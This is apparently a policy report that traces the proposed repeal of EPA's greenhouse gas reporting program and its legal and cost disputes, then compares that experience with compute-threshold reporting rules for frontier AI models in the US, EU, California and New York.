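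EPA has set national greenhouse gas standards for only a few source categories, and most other industries in the GHGRP never came close to getting one. Makers of cement, lime, glass and ammonia have reported for more than a decade without a standard, although some new or expanded plants had to address greenhouse gases in their permits. EPA agreed in a 2010 legal settlement to propose standards for oil refineries but never did. In 2013 it refused a request to regulate methane from coal mines, citing limited resources, even though underground mines were already reporting their emissions. In these cases EPA lacked the staff or political support to write a rule, and more data would not have given it either.

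EPA (2025) proposed to end most of the GHGRP, saying the programme was "not directly related to a potential regulation". That is fair for many source categories, but the agency had used the programme to distribute HFC allowances four years earlier, and Congress had written a charge that could not work without it.

### Is reporting a first step toward control?

Companies that oppose a reporting rule often fear that limits will follow. The fear was justified for ships and in California and Australia, but in those cases governments were already planning or considering limits and required the reports as a step toward them. The GHGRP began without such a plan, and most of the industries it covers still have no federal limit. A company trying to predict limits would therefore learn more from a government's stated targets than from a reporting rule.

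Reporting does make limits easier to impose. Congress could define the methane charge in a few lines because subpart W already specified who had to report and how to calculate emissions. If lawmakers had first needed to create a measurement system, the charge would have taken years longer, and a later Congress might have stopped it at an earlier stage. Companies that want to delay regulation are right to see reporting as a threat, even if the government has no immediate plan to regulate.

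Reported data can also show that a rule is unnecessary or too costly. Semiconductor factories create small amounts of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. For its HFC programme, EPA used GHGRP reports to estimate that the reporting factories together generated 6 to 9 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2019, and that no factory generated more than 1.1 tonnes. At 14,800 tonnes of CO2e per tonne, even 9 tonnes equals about 0.04 percent of the national consumption baseline. EPA decided that this by-product would not count as production, so the factories did not need allowances for it.

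Better information can also spare companies a badly designed rule. IPAA complained that EPA wrote the 2012 oil and gas standards too quickly and then had to revise them repeatedly. A few years of reports beforehand could have helped the agency find some of its mistakes before companies bought equipment to comply, though the agency would still have faced the deadline.

It is harder to find a case where reported data led a government to abandon a whole rule because of its cost. Such cases may be more common than they appear, since agencies rarely announce rules they considered but never proposed. The semiconductor example suggests that reporting is likely to benefit companies with small emissions, because the data show how little they emit. Companies with large emissions have more reason to resist reporting, and theirs are the reports a regulator needs most.

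## Keeping a reporting programme in force

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of the GHGRP. Its *Proposed Rule* (2025) would permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories after the 2024 reporting year. The exception is petroleum and natural gas systems, which report under subpart W. The proposal would remove local gas distributors from that category and suspend reporting for its nine other segments, such as production and pipelines, until 2034. EPA has not finalized the proposal, so the duty to report still applies.

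The 46 categories include power plants, refineries, steelworks, landfills and all the fuel suppliers, whose reports roughly double the programme's coverage. EPA added five of the categories, including ceramics and calcium carbide, only in April 2024. Those five cover fewer than 50 sites, which had not yet filed reports.

EPA's proposal, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), would also affect old data. Companies would no longer have to keep their records or correct past reports, and EPA would not maintain the software that accepts corrections. If the owner of a cement works discovered in 2028 that its 2023 figure was wrong, the error would stay in the public data.

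Oil and gas reporting would also cover less when it resumed. Suppose a gas processing plant emits 12,000 tonnes of CO2e from leaks and vents and 20,000 tonnes from its engines and heaters. It reports the engines and heaters under the general combustion category, and its total of 32,000 tonnes is above the 25,000-tonne threshold. The proposal would abolish the combustion category, so only the 12,000 tonnes would count. EPA estimated that 67 percent of the plants in this position would fall below the threshold. It asked for comments on keeping the combustion category for oil and gas sites.

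EPA considered less frequent reports, shorter forms and a voluntary programme. It expected voluntary reports to be incomplete and hard to verify, and it concluded that the law did not support any of these options.

### The dispute over section 114

EPA created the programme under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which provides that the agency "may" demand information to develop certain plans and emission standards, to find violations, or to carry out almost any other provision of the Act. It can do so on a "one-time, periodic or continuous basis".

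EPA's main argument is that section 114 does not authorise most of the programme. The agency says that because yearly reports are expensive, they must be closely linked to something the Act requires it to do. It sees no such link for most of the industries, since it has not written greenhouse gas standards for them and does not plan to. EPA acknowledges that it previously read the law differently.

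As a fallback, EPA argues that section 114 permits the programme but does not require it, and that the Administrator no longer considers the information necessary. If it needed data for a future standard, it could send a one-off request to the industry concerned.

If a court upheld the repeal as a matter of discretion, a later administration could restart reporting with a new rule, but if the court agreed that section 114 gives no authority, Congress would have to act first.

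The law's wording is a problem for the main argument, because Congress expressly allowed continuous collection and listed very broad purposes. In 2009 EPA cited its research on voluntary pollution prevention as one such purpose. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Repeal* (2025), written for a group of more than 700 former EPA staff and appointees, argues that the agency has the power and the duty to address harm from greenhouse gases. EDGI (2025), the research network behind Barrett and colleagues' analysis, called the legal basis for the repeal questionable.

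EPA's own account of how it has used the data weakens the claim that they serve no purpose. In the proposal, EPA says it analysed GHGRP reports for its 2016 standards on oil and gas and on landfills, and for its 2024 power-plant standards. It argues that targeted requests would have worked as well. That might be true for a single standard, but if nobody took measurements in 2027, a request sent in 2030 can't recover them.

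The fallback argument is harder to defeat, because "may" normally leaves an agency a choice. A court would still expect EPA to give good reasons and to consider those who rely on the programme. EPA's case may be weakest on reliance, because it names several such groups, including companies claiming tax credits and states, but says their uses don't count because they are not purposes of the Clean Air Act.

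Congress's 2008 instruction to write a reporting rule gives the programme little protection. EPA says the instruction, and a further $6.5 million the next year, covered issuing and starting the rule, not running it indefinitely. EPA also wrote in 2009 that section 114 alone would have been enough authority for the rule. That statement helps EPA dismiss the instruction, but it contradicts the agency's new reading of section 114.

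### The budget law and the endangerment finding

Oil and gas reporting has a separate legal basis in section 136 of the Act, which contains the methane charge. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, postponed the charge to emissions in 2034. EPA concluded that it had no duty to collect reports before then. It went further in its press release, saying that "in accordance with the law" it would not collect subpart W data until 2034.

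The budget law changed the date of the charge but did not require EPA to stop collecting reports. Section 136 required the agency to make subpart W reports reflect companies' total methane emissions, and it mentioned the reports separately from the calculation of charges. An opponent could therefore argue that Congress wanted accurate reports whether or not companies were paying the charge. EPA responds that the reports have no legal purpose until the charge applies.

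In February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks. States and environmental groups challenged the rescission in court. The reporting rule does not depend on the finding. EPA issued the rule in October 2009, two months before the finding, and section 114 does not require an endangerment finding.

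The rescission still helps EPA's case for ending the programme, because each limit the agency repeals leaves it with one fewer use for the data. For example, some of the power-plant standards that EPA repealed in September 2026 assumed that plants would capture their carbon dioxide, and EPA had used GHGRP reports on captured and stored gas to prepare those standards. The argument is partly circular, since the agency removes the limits and then says no limit needs the data. It is also incomplete while the methane standards for landfills and oil and gas remain in force.

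### Where the $2.4 billion comes from

EPA says the repeal would save companies up to $2.4 billion. The estimate starts with what it costs them to report for one year:

| Part of the yearly cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Programme as it stood before 2024 | 95.2 |
| General revisions of April 2024 | 5.4 |
| Oil and gas revisions of May 2024 | 183.6 |
| Adjustment for 2024 wages and the number of reporters | 18.6 |
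| Total, after rounding | 302.7 |

EPA assumed that companies would save the whole amount for nine years, from 2025 to 2033. In 2034, when most oil and gas reporting resumes, they would save only $49.7 million:

9 × 302.7 + 49.7 = $2,774 million

The agency then discounted later savings, because a dollar saved in 2033 is worth less than a dollar saved now. The discounted total is $2.4 billion at a rate of 3 percent and $2.0 billion at 7 percent.

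Most of the saving comes from the nine oil and gas segments whose reporting EPA would only suspend. Permanently ending reporting for the 46 other categories and gas distribution would save $49.7 million a year, or about $420 million of the $2.4 billion. The other $2 billion comes from the nine segments, mainly because they would avoid the better methane measurements that Congress ordered in 2022. A briefing paper published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects government documents, put the cost outside subpart W at $41 million a year for about 5,700 reporters, or roughly $7,200 each. The oil and gas figure works out at about $90,000 for each of some 2,800 reporters.

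EPA left out the cost of rebuilding monitoring systems in 2034 and acknowledged that this could overstate that year's saving. The total also includes $579 million, almost a quarter of the total, for full savings in 2025 and 2026, but the rule has stayed in force and companies have had to keep monitoring. A repeal could now save them only the work of preparing and filing the reports for those years.

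The calculation does not include the value of the data. EPA said the effects on states, other agencies and the public were too uncertain to quantify. The $2.4 billion is therefore an estimate of what companies would stop spending, and it cannot show whether the country would be better off.

### Why some companies want to keep reporting

Oil and gas companies defended the programme while pressing EPA to weaken the 2024 methane revision, according to documents the National Security Archive (2026) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The figures in the cost table may explain why they did both. Before the revision, reporting cost all industries combined $95 million a year. The revision costs oil and gas companies nearly twice that and raises their reported emissions.

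Foreign buyers are one reason to want a federal programme. The EU's methane regulation, as adopted in 2024, requires importers of oil and gas to show from January 2027 that producers measure and report methane in a way equivalent to the EU's rules. Gas from many American producers mixes in pipelines before it reaches an export terminal, so an exporter can't easily tell whose gas is on a ship. A national programme with government checks could cover all of it. Without one, exporters would need certificates from individual producers or some way of tracing the gas.

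Some tax credits also rely on EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP). Companies that store carbon dioxide underground can claim up to $85 a tonne, and Treasury's rules for the credit refer to monitoring plans and yearly reports filed under the GHGRP. If EPA stopped approving the plans, companies would need another way to prove that the gas had stayed underground. As a stopgap, the Internal Revenue Service said in December 2025 that an independent engineer or geologist could certify the storage if EPA's reporting system was unavailable for 2025 data. Rules for other energy tax credits also refer to parts of the GHGRP, and EPA expects Treasury to rewrite them where necessary.

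A single federal method also saves work for companies that operate in several states. EPA says about 20 states have their own greenhouse gas reporting, and some adopt the federal rule by reference or take data from EPA's software. If the federal text disappeared, each state would have to copy it or write its own. A company with plants in ten states could then have to calculate the same kind of emissions in several ways.

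Reputation probably matters as well. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing all rules would show how untrustworthy they are. An official figure also helps a company when aerial surveys produce a higher one.

These reasons do not apply to every reporter. The food-processing plant described earlier exports no gas and claims no storage credit, so repeal would save its owner several thousand dollars a year. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked EPA to postpone the deadline for 2025 data, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*.

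### The moving deadline

EPA has changed the usual deadline of 31 March for two years running:

| Date | What EPA did |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | Moved the deadline for 2024 data to 30 May 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | Published the repeal proposal, with a deadline of 10 June 2026 for 2025 data if reporting continued |
| 27 February 2026 | Moved the deadline for 2025 data to 30 October 2026 |
| 8 October 2026 | Moved it again, to 10 March 2027 |

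According to the February rule (Federal Register, 2026), EPA had received more than 50,000 comments on the proposal and expected to decide on it by July 2026. The few comments about the deadline all supported an extension. July passed without a decision. Three weeks before the October deadline, EPA issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. EPA (2026) said the extra time would let it consider the comments on the repeal and let companies benefit from any changes for 2025. EPA appears not to have issued a final rule on the repeal by early December.

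If nothing changes, companies will have to file their 2025 and 2026 reports within three weeks of each other, because the 2026 data are due on 31 March 2027. EPA usually publishes data seven to eight months after the deadline. On that schedule, the public would see the 2025 figures in October or November 2027, almost two years after 2025 ended.

EPA is late in publishing the 2024 data. Companies filed them by the end of May 2025, so EPA would normally have published them around January 2026. The public's main source for that year is the Environmental Integrity Project's copy. Freedom of information requests can obtain only data that EPA holds, so they can't make up for reports that companies never filed.

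Repeated extensions have had some of the effects of a repeal. Companies still have to measure their emissions, but the government has received no yearly reports for any period after 2024, except any that companies chose to file early. A postponement is also less likely to draw a lawsuit than a repeal, because it leaves the duty to report in place and most of the companies that report welcome it.

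### What could replace the federal data

EPA suggests that other federal surveys could fill part of the gap. Its example is the Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey, which collects fuel-use data from a sample of factories every four years. Fuel use is enough to estimate carbon dioxide from boilers, but not the carbon dioxide that limestone releases in a cement kiln or the methane from a landfill. EPA accepts that the survey is less detailed and covers fewer sources.

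| Substitute | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Federal energy survey | Fuel use at a sample of factories | Figures for individual sites, and emissions from raw materials |
| State reporting rules | Reports from sites in about 20 states | Sites in all other states |
| California's company disclosure law | Company-wide totals | Figures for individual sites |
| University of Maryland inventory | National emissions | Reports by individual sites |
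| Satellites and aircraft | Methane from regions and large leaks | Most small sources, and the equipment responsible |

State programmes come closest to the original. California has long had its own, and New York adopted a reporting rule in late 2025. But Texas, where a gap would matter most, has no comparable programme. Barrett and colleagues found that direct emissions grew more there between 2016 and 2023 than in any other state. In Illinois, they fell from 107 to 72 million tonnes over the same period. Without reports from Texas, data from the states that still collected it could give a misleadingly good picture of the country.

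California also requires by law that companies doing business in the state with more than $1 billion in revenue disclose their total emissions. The law applies to companies based elsewhere, so it covers some emissions that state site reports miss, though it doesn't require figures for each plant. Johnson (2026), in *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*, reports that the state's air regulator postponed the deadline in June 2026 and planned limited changes to the rules.

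Private efforts, such as the University of Maryland inventory that Lyon describes, tend to replace the national totals. But a national inventory becomes harder to prepare if the site reports behind it stop. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, estimates emissions from individual sites with satellite images and models, but modellers still need site measurements to test their estimates. Private instruments can also fail. In June 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund lost contact with its MethaneSAT satellite, which had been in orbit for little more than a year.

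None of these substitutes can compel a plant in Texas to measure its fuel and certify the result. A state could require this of its own plants, and Congress could require it of plants in every state.

### What a missing year does

The pandemic shows how much a single year can matter. Direct emitters reported 2,862 million tonnes in 2019. The total fell by about 9 percent in 2020, to roughly 2,600 million, and recovered to about 2,710 million in 2021. If the 2020 reports were missing, an analyst would probably draw a straight line between the years on either side:

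(2,862 + 2,710) ÷ 2 = 2,786 million tonnes

That estimate is about 7 percent too high. It would also turn a sudden fall and a partial recovery into a gentle decline, which might look like the result of cleaner equipment.

EPA's proposal would leave a gap of nine years for oil and gas. Suppose a gas plant emits 60,000 tonnes in 2024 and 40,000 tonnes in 2034. Its owner might have repaired the plant at the start of 2025 or at the end of 2033:

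Early repair: 9 × 40,000 = 360,000 tonnes emitted in the missing years

Late repair: 9 × 60,000 = 540,000 tonnes

Both cases produce the same first and last reports, although the late repair puts 50 percent more into the air. The regulator also could not connect the cut to its cause, such as a new standard, a change of owner or a fall in gas prices.

This gap comes at a particularly bad time because the methods for calculating methane emissions are changing, with most of the 2024 revision first applying to data for 2025. If a company reported 3,000 tonnes for 2024 and 4,000 for 2025, most of the increase would probably come from the new method, since its equipment would have changed little in a year. If the next figure after 2024 were for 2034, nobody could separate the effect of better counting from ten years of real change. EPA also intends to revise the methods again before reporting resumes.

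A gap in reporting can also delay later rules. The caps on ship emissions and refrigerant gases both relied on past reports. If reporting had lapsed, a government that wanted to limit methane in 2030 would have no reports for the years just before the limit. It could use old data, which would favour companies that had since shrunk, or restart reporting and wait, which would give companies time to inflate their figures.

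### Discretion, statute and treaty

Reporting schemes differ in who has the power to end them.

| Data | What requires companies or governments to report | Who can end the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Most GHGRP categories | An EPA rule under a general power to collect information | EPA, through a new rule |
| Nine oil and gas segments | An EPA rule that a methane charge depends on | Congress, though EPA says it can suspend reports until 2034 |
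| Power plants' carbon dioxide | A 1990 act of Congress | Congress |
| Toxics Release Inventory | A 1986 act of Congress | Congress |
| European pollutant register | An EU regulation that carries out the Kyiv Protocol | The European Parliament and the Council, though the Protocol would still bind them |

An agency with discretion can start quickly and adjust the details without new legislation. EPA added source categories and corrected its methods many times this way. But a later administration can use the same discretion to undo the work, after public comment and subject to court review.

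Reporting is harder to end when a specific law requires it. Power plants produced 57 percent of directly reported emissions in 2023, and most of them would keep sending EPA their carbon dioxide data under the 1990 law even if the GHGRP ended. Ending the GHGRP would therefore lose less direct data than the number of abolished categories suggests, and most of the loss would be in other industries. EPA weakened the Toxics Release Inventory in 2006 by letting more sites file a short form without release figures, but Congress restored the old requirements in 2009, in the same spending act that gave EPA $6.5 million for greenhouse gas reporting.

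Tying reports to a use gives them only limited protection. Congress tied methane reports to the methane charge, and when it postponed the charge, EPA argued that the reports could wait too. EPA would have had less room to argue this if the law had required yearly reports regardless of the charge. Australia's reporting law, for example, outlasted its carbon price.

Congress can also stop a reporting duty by withholding money. Farms that store manure are one of the 46 categories in EPA's proposal, but they have never reported, because spending laws have barred the agency from using any funds to collect their data.

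In Europe, the register is required by both the Kyiv Protocol and the EU regulation that turns the treaty into duties for companies and national governments. Lawmakers can still remove reporting requirements that go beyond the treaty. For example, the Commission plans to excuse farms from reporting on energy, water and raw materials, information the Protocol does not require.

The treaty would be much weaker without the regulation. The European Commission can take a national government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the court can eventually impose fines. The United Nations climate convention, which requires countries to submit national inventories, has no similar penalty. The United States was still a party to the convention when EPA first failed to release the national inventory.

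## What compute reporting rules have required

Executive Order 14110 was the closest AI counterpart to a reporting-only threshold. It required developers of the largest AI models to tell the US government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found, but it did not limit what they could train. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The EU and California also use training compute to decide which developers their rules cover, but those developers must do more than report.

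### How developers estimate training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute, counted in operations (FLOP), from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent, partly because chips wait for data and for each other.

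*Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own language models, applies this method as set out in EU guidance. In one short stage of training, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds. Each could perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer put utilisation at 30 percent:

16 × 10,674 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 = 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Adding up every stage gave 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the developer's largest model. Even at full utilisation the total would have been 7.1 × 10²³, about 7 percent of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A developer this far below a threshold doesn't need to know its utilisation precisely, but one close to it does.

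The second method uses the size of the model and its training data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the parameters used.

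### Executive Order 14110

The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Nobody can test a model for such risks before training it, so the order used compute as a provisional test until the Commerce Department set its own. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three thresholds:

| What the threshold applied to | Threshold |
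|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations |
| Computing clusters in a single data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with networking above 100 gigabits a second |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but only 1 percent of the general one.

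Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to say who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters) and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report where it was and how much computing power it had, even if they were not training a model on it.

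A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 percent utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The time it needs to reach the general model threshold is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster at the reporting threshold would reach the biological threshold in 42 minutes. It would need about 44,000 of the chips in the *Thomson* example. The cluster reports could show the government who was able to train a model above 10²⁶ operations within a month. A cluster half the size could train such a model in 58 days. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

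Clusters have since grown well beyond this size. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly seven times the cluster threshold, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about four days at the same utilisation.

The order also required Commerce to propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This part relied on a law on economic emergencies. The reports from American developers were based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information to check that industry can supply the national defence.

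### The proposed quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) proposed regular reports that September.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large clusters, including any planned within six months. A developer intending to start a large run in August would have to report it by 15 April, whereas an emission report covers a year that has already ended. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters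 in a row before it could stop.

The bureau proposed to raise the networking speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits a second and to drop the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It planned a separate survey for biological models. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training, would count as two operations. Without such a convention, two developers could report totals for the same training run that differed by a factor of two.

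The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and would have had to report. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time.

The bureau justified using the Defense Production Act by arguing that makers of military equipment would increasingly build these models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether an enemy could use them to develop weapons. The act required the bureau to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm the national defence.

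Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. Congress had never passed a law requiring these reports, so Trump could end them without its approval. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. The order covered training in progress, so xAI may already have had to report it, but companies' answers are secret, so the public can't tell whether it did. The general model threshold may have produced very few reports while it was in force.

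### Thresholds that bring further duties

The order required only information. In the EU, California and New York, crossing a threshold brings other duties as well:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What developers report to the government | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results | Nothing |
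| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | That a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and serious incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Critical safety incidents and, for large developers, risks from using models internally | Publish a report on each new model and, for large developers, publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, for large developers |

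The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on compute itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception.

The legal test is harder to apply than a fixed compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the threshold stays the same. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times less, would still have to notify the Commission. The paper also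 argues that a model with high-impact capabilities must separately meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The paper also notes that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures.

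The Commission can place a model below the threshold under the heavier duties by designating it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should consider using this power for ESM3, which used a tenth of the threshold amount. Designation could also matter for models that do more computation when they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that makes repeated attempts at each answer. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts the computation used to answer questions.

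### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, that count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning would cross the threshold, because the two stages together total 1.1 × 10²⁶.

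California uses compute only to determine which developers are covered. Crossing the threshold does not itself trigger a notice to the state, and developers do not have to publish how much compute they used. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it can penalise these developers for breaking their own commitments.

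New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How many models exceed each threshold

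No government has published a count of models above its threshold. Epoch AI's figures are the best substitute:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 by May 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | At least 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more that might exceed it |
| 10²⁶ | Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4 identified, with about 30 projected by the start of 2027 |

The figures for 10²³ and 10²⁵ are now minimums, because developers have released many more models since the count. The 33 models above 10²⁵ came from 12 organisations, including Mistral and Inflection, which are much smaller than Google or OpenAI. The list excludes models that developers never made public, and it doesn't count variants of one base model separately.

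Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends past trends in spending, hardware and the number of models to project how many will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. Its cautious scenario gives about 10 models by 2027, and its most aggressive one about 80. The central projection passes 200 by 2030. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. A threshold that applies to only a few leading models today could therefore cover dozens within two or three years.

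Most of these counts rest on estimates, because many developers disclose too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI rated its compute figure as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For some of the others, it estimated compute from their scores on standard tests. When tested on models whose compute was known, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2, so a model with an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily be below the EU threshold.

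It can be unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, as with Inflection-2.5. Its developer said training took 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under 10²⁵. Epoch AI listed the model anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model whose developer had reported 10²⁵. A regulator could settle the question by asking the company for its records.

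### The position in December 2026

The EU and California thresholds are in force, and New York's will take effect within weeks. The US federal government has no compute reporting rule. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, instead asks developers to let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified test of a model's hacking abilities determines which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, so a major developer could decline and leave a gap in coverage.

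The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's duties would grow with its size. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties, in addition to those above |
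|---|---|---|
| Any developer above 10²⁶ | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with the Commerce Department, follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, report catastrophic risks |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

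The bill's registration and incident reports would give the Commerce Department information, much as Biden's order did. But the department could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override state laws on the same subjects, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to review the compute threshold at least every two years, and would let it raise the threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations as dangerous as one above 10²⁶ is today, Commerce would have to ask Congress to change the law. Under a stricter bill from 2025, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition of the models it covered, but only Congress could have approved it, according to Biometric Update.

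Other proposals differ on where to set the threshold and what it should trigger. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would set it at 10²⁵. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Epoch AI's counts partly support his objection, since a cluster at the old reporting threshold could train such a model in three days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

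None of these proposals has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Governments have so far made little visible use of the information they have collected. Commerce has not published the answers to its 2024 survey, and there is no public sign that they led to a rule. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report. Those summaries will cover accidents and near misses, but not how much compute anyone used.

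## Designing a compute reporting threshold from the emissions experience

A government that wanted reports on large AI training runs would face most of the choices EPA faced, starting with what to count and where to set the threshold. Research on AI reporting has borrowed mainly from banking, aviation and healthcare. The comparisons with emissions reporting below are this report's own inferences, and the coverage figures are new calculations from public estimates.

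### What to count

Training compute, like carbon dioxide from boilers, is fairly easy to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can calculate it cheaply from a model's design or from hardware records. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, but can't test the finished model's capabilities until training ends.

Compute predicts harm much less reliably than tonnes of carbon dioxide do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations: more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater capabilities, and greater capabilities usually mean more risk. Grok 4 shows how weak these correlations can be. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors.

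Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. They found that later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that developers often repeat it many times for one model. The EU and California also count the later stages, which now looks safer because developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training.

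A regulator can avoid depending on either definition by asking developers to report the compute for each stage separately, much as EPA asks for data on individual boilers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends an itemised report that gives the calculation and the result for each activity, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. If a developer reported 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the regulator could work out the developer's position under both definitions. It could also recalculate the totals in old reports if the law changed.

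Some compute can still go uncounted. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model answers questions.

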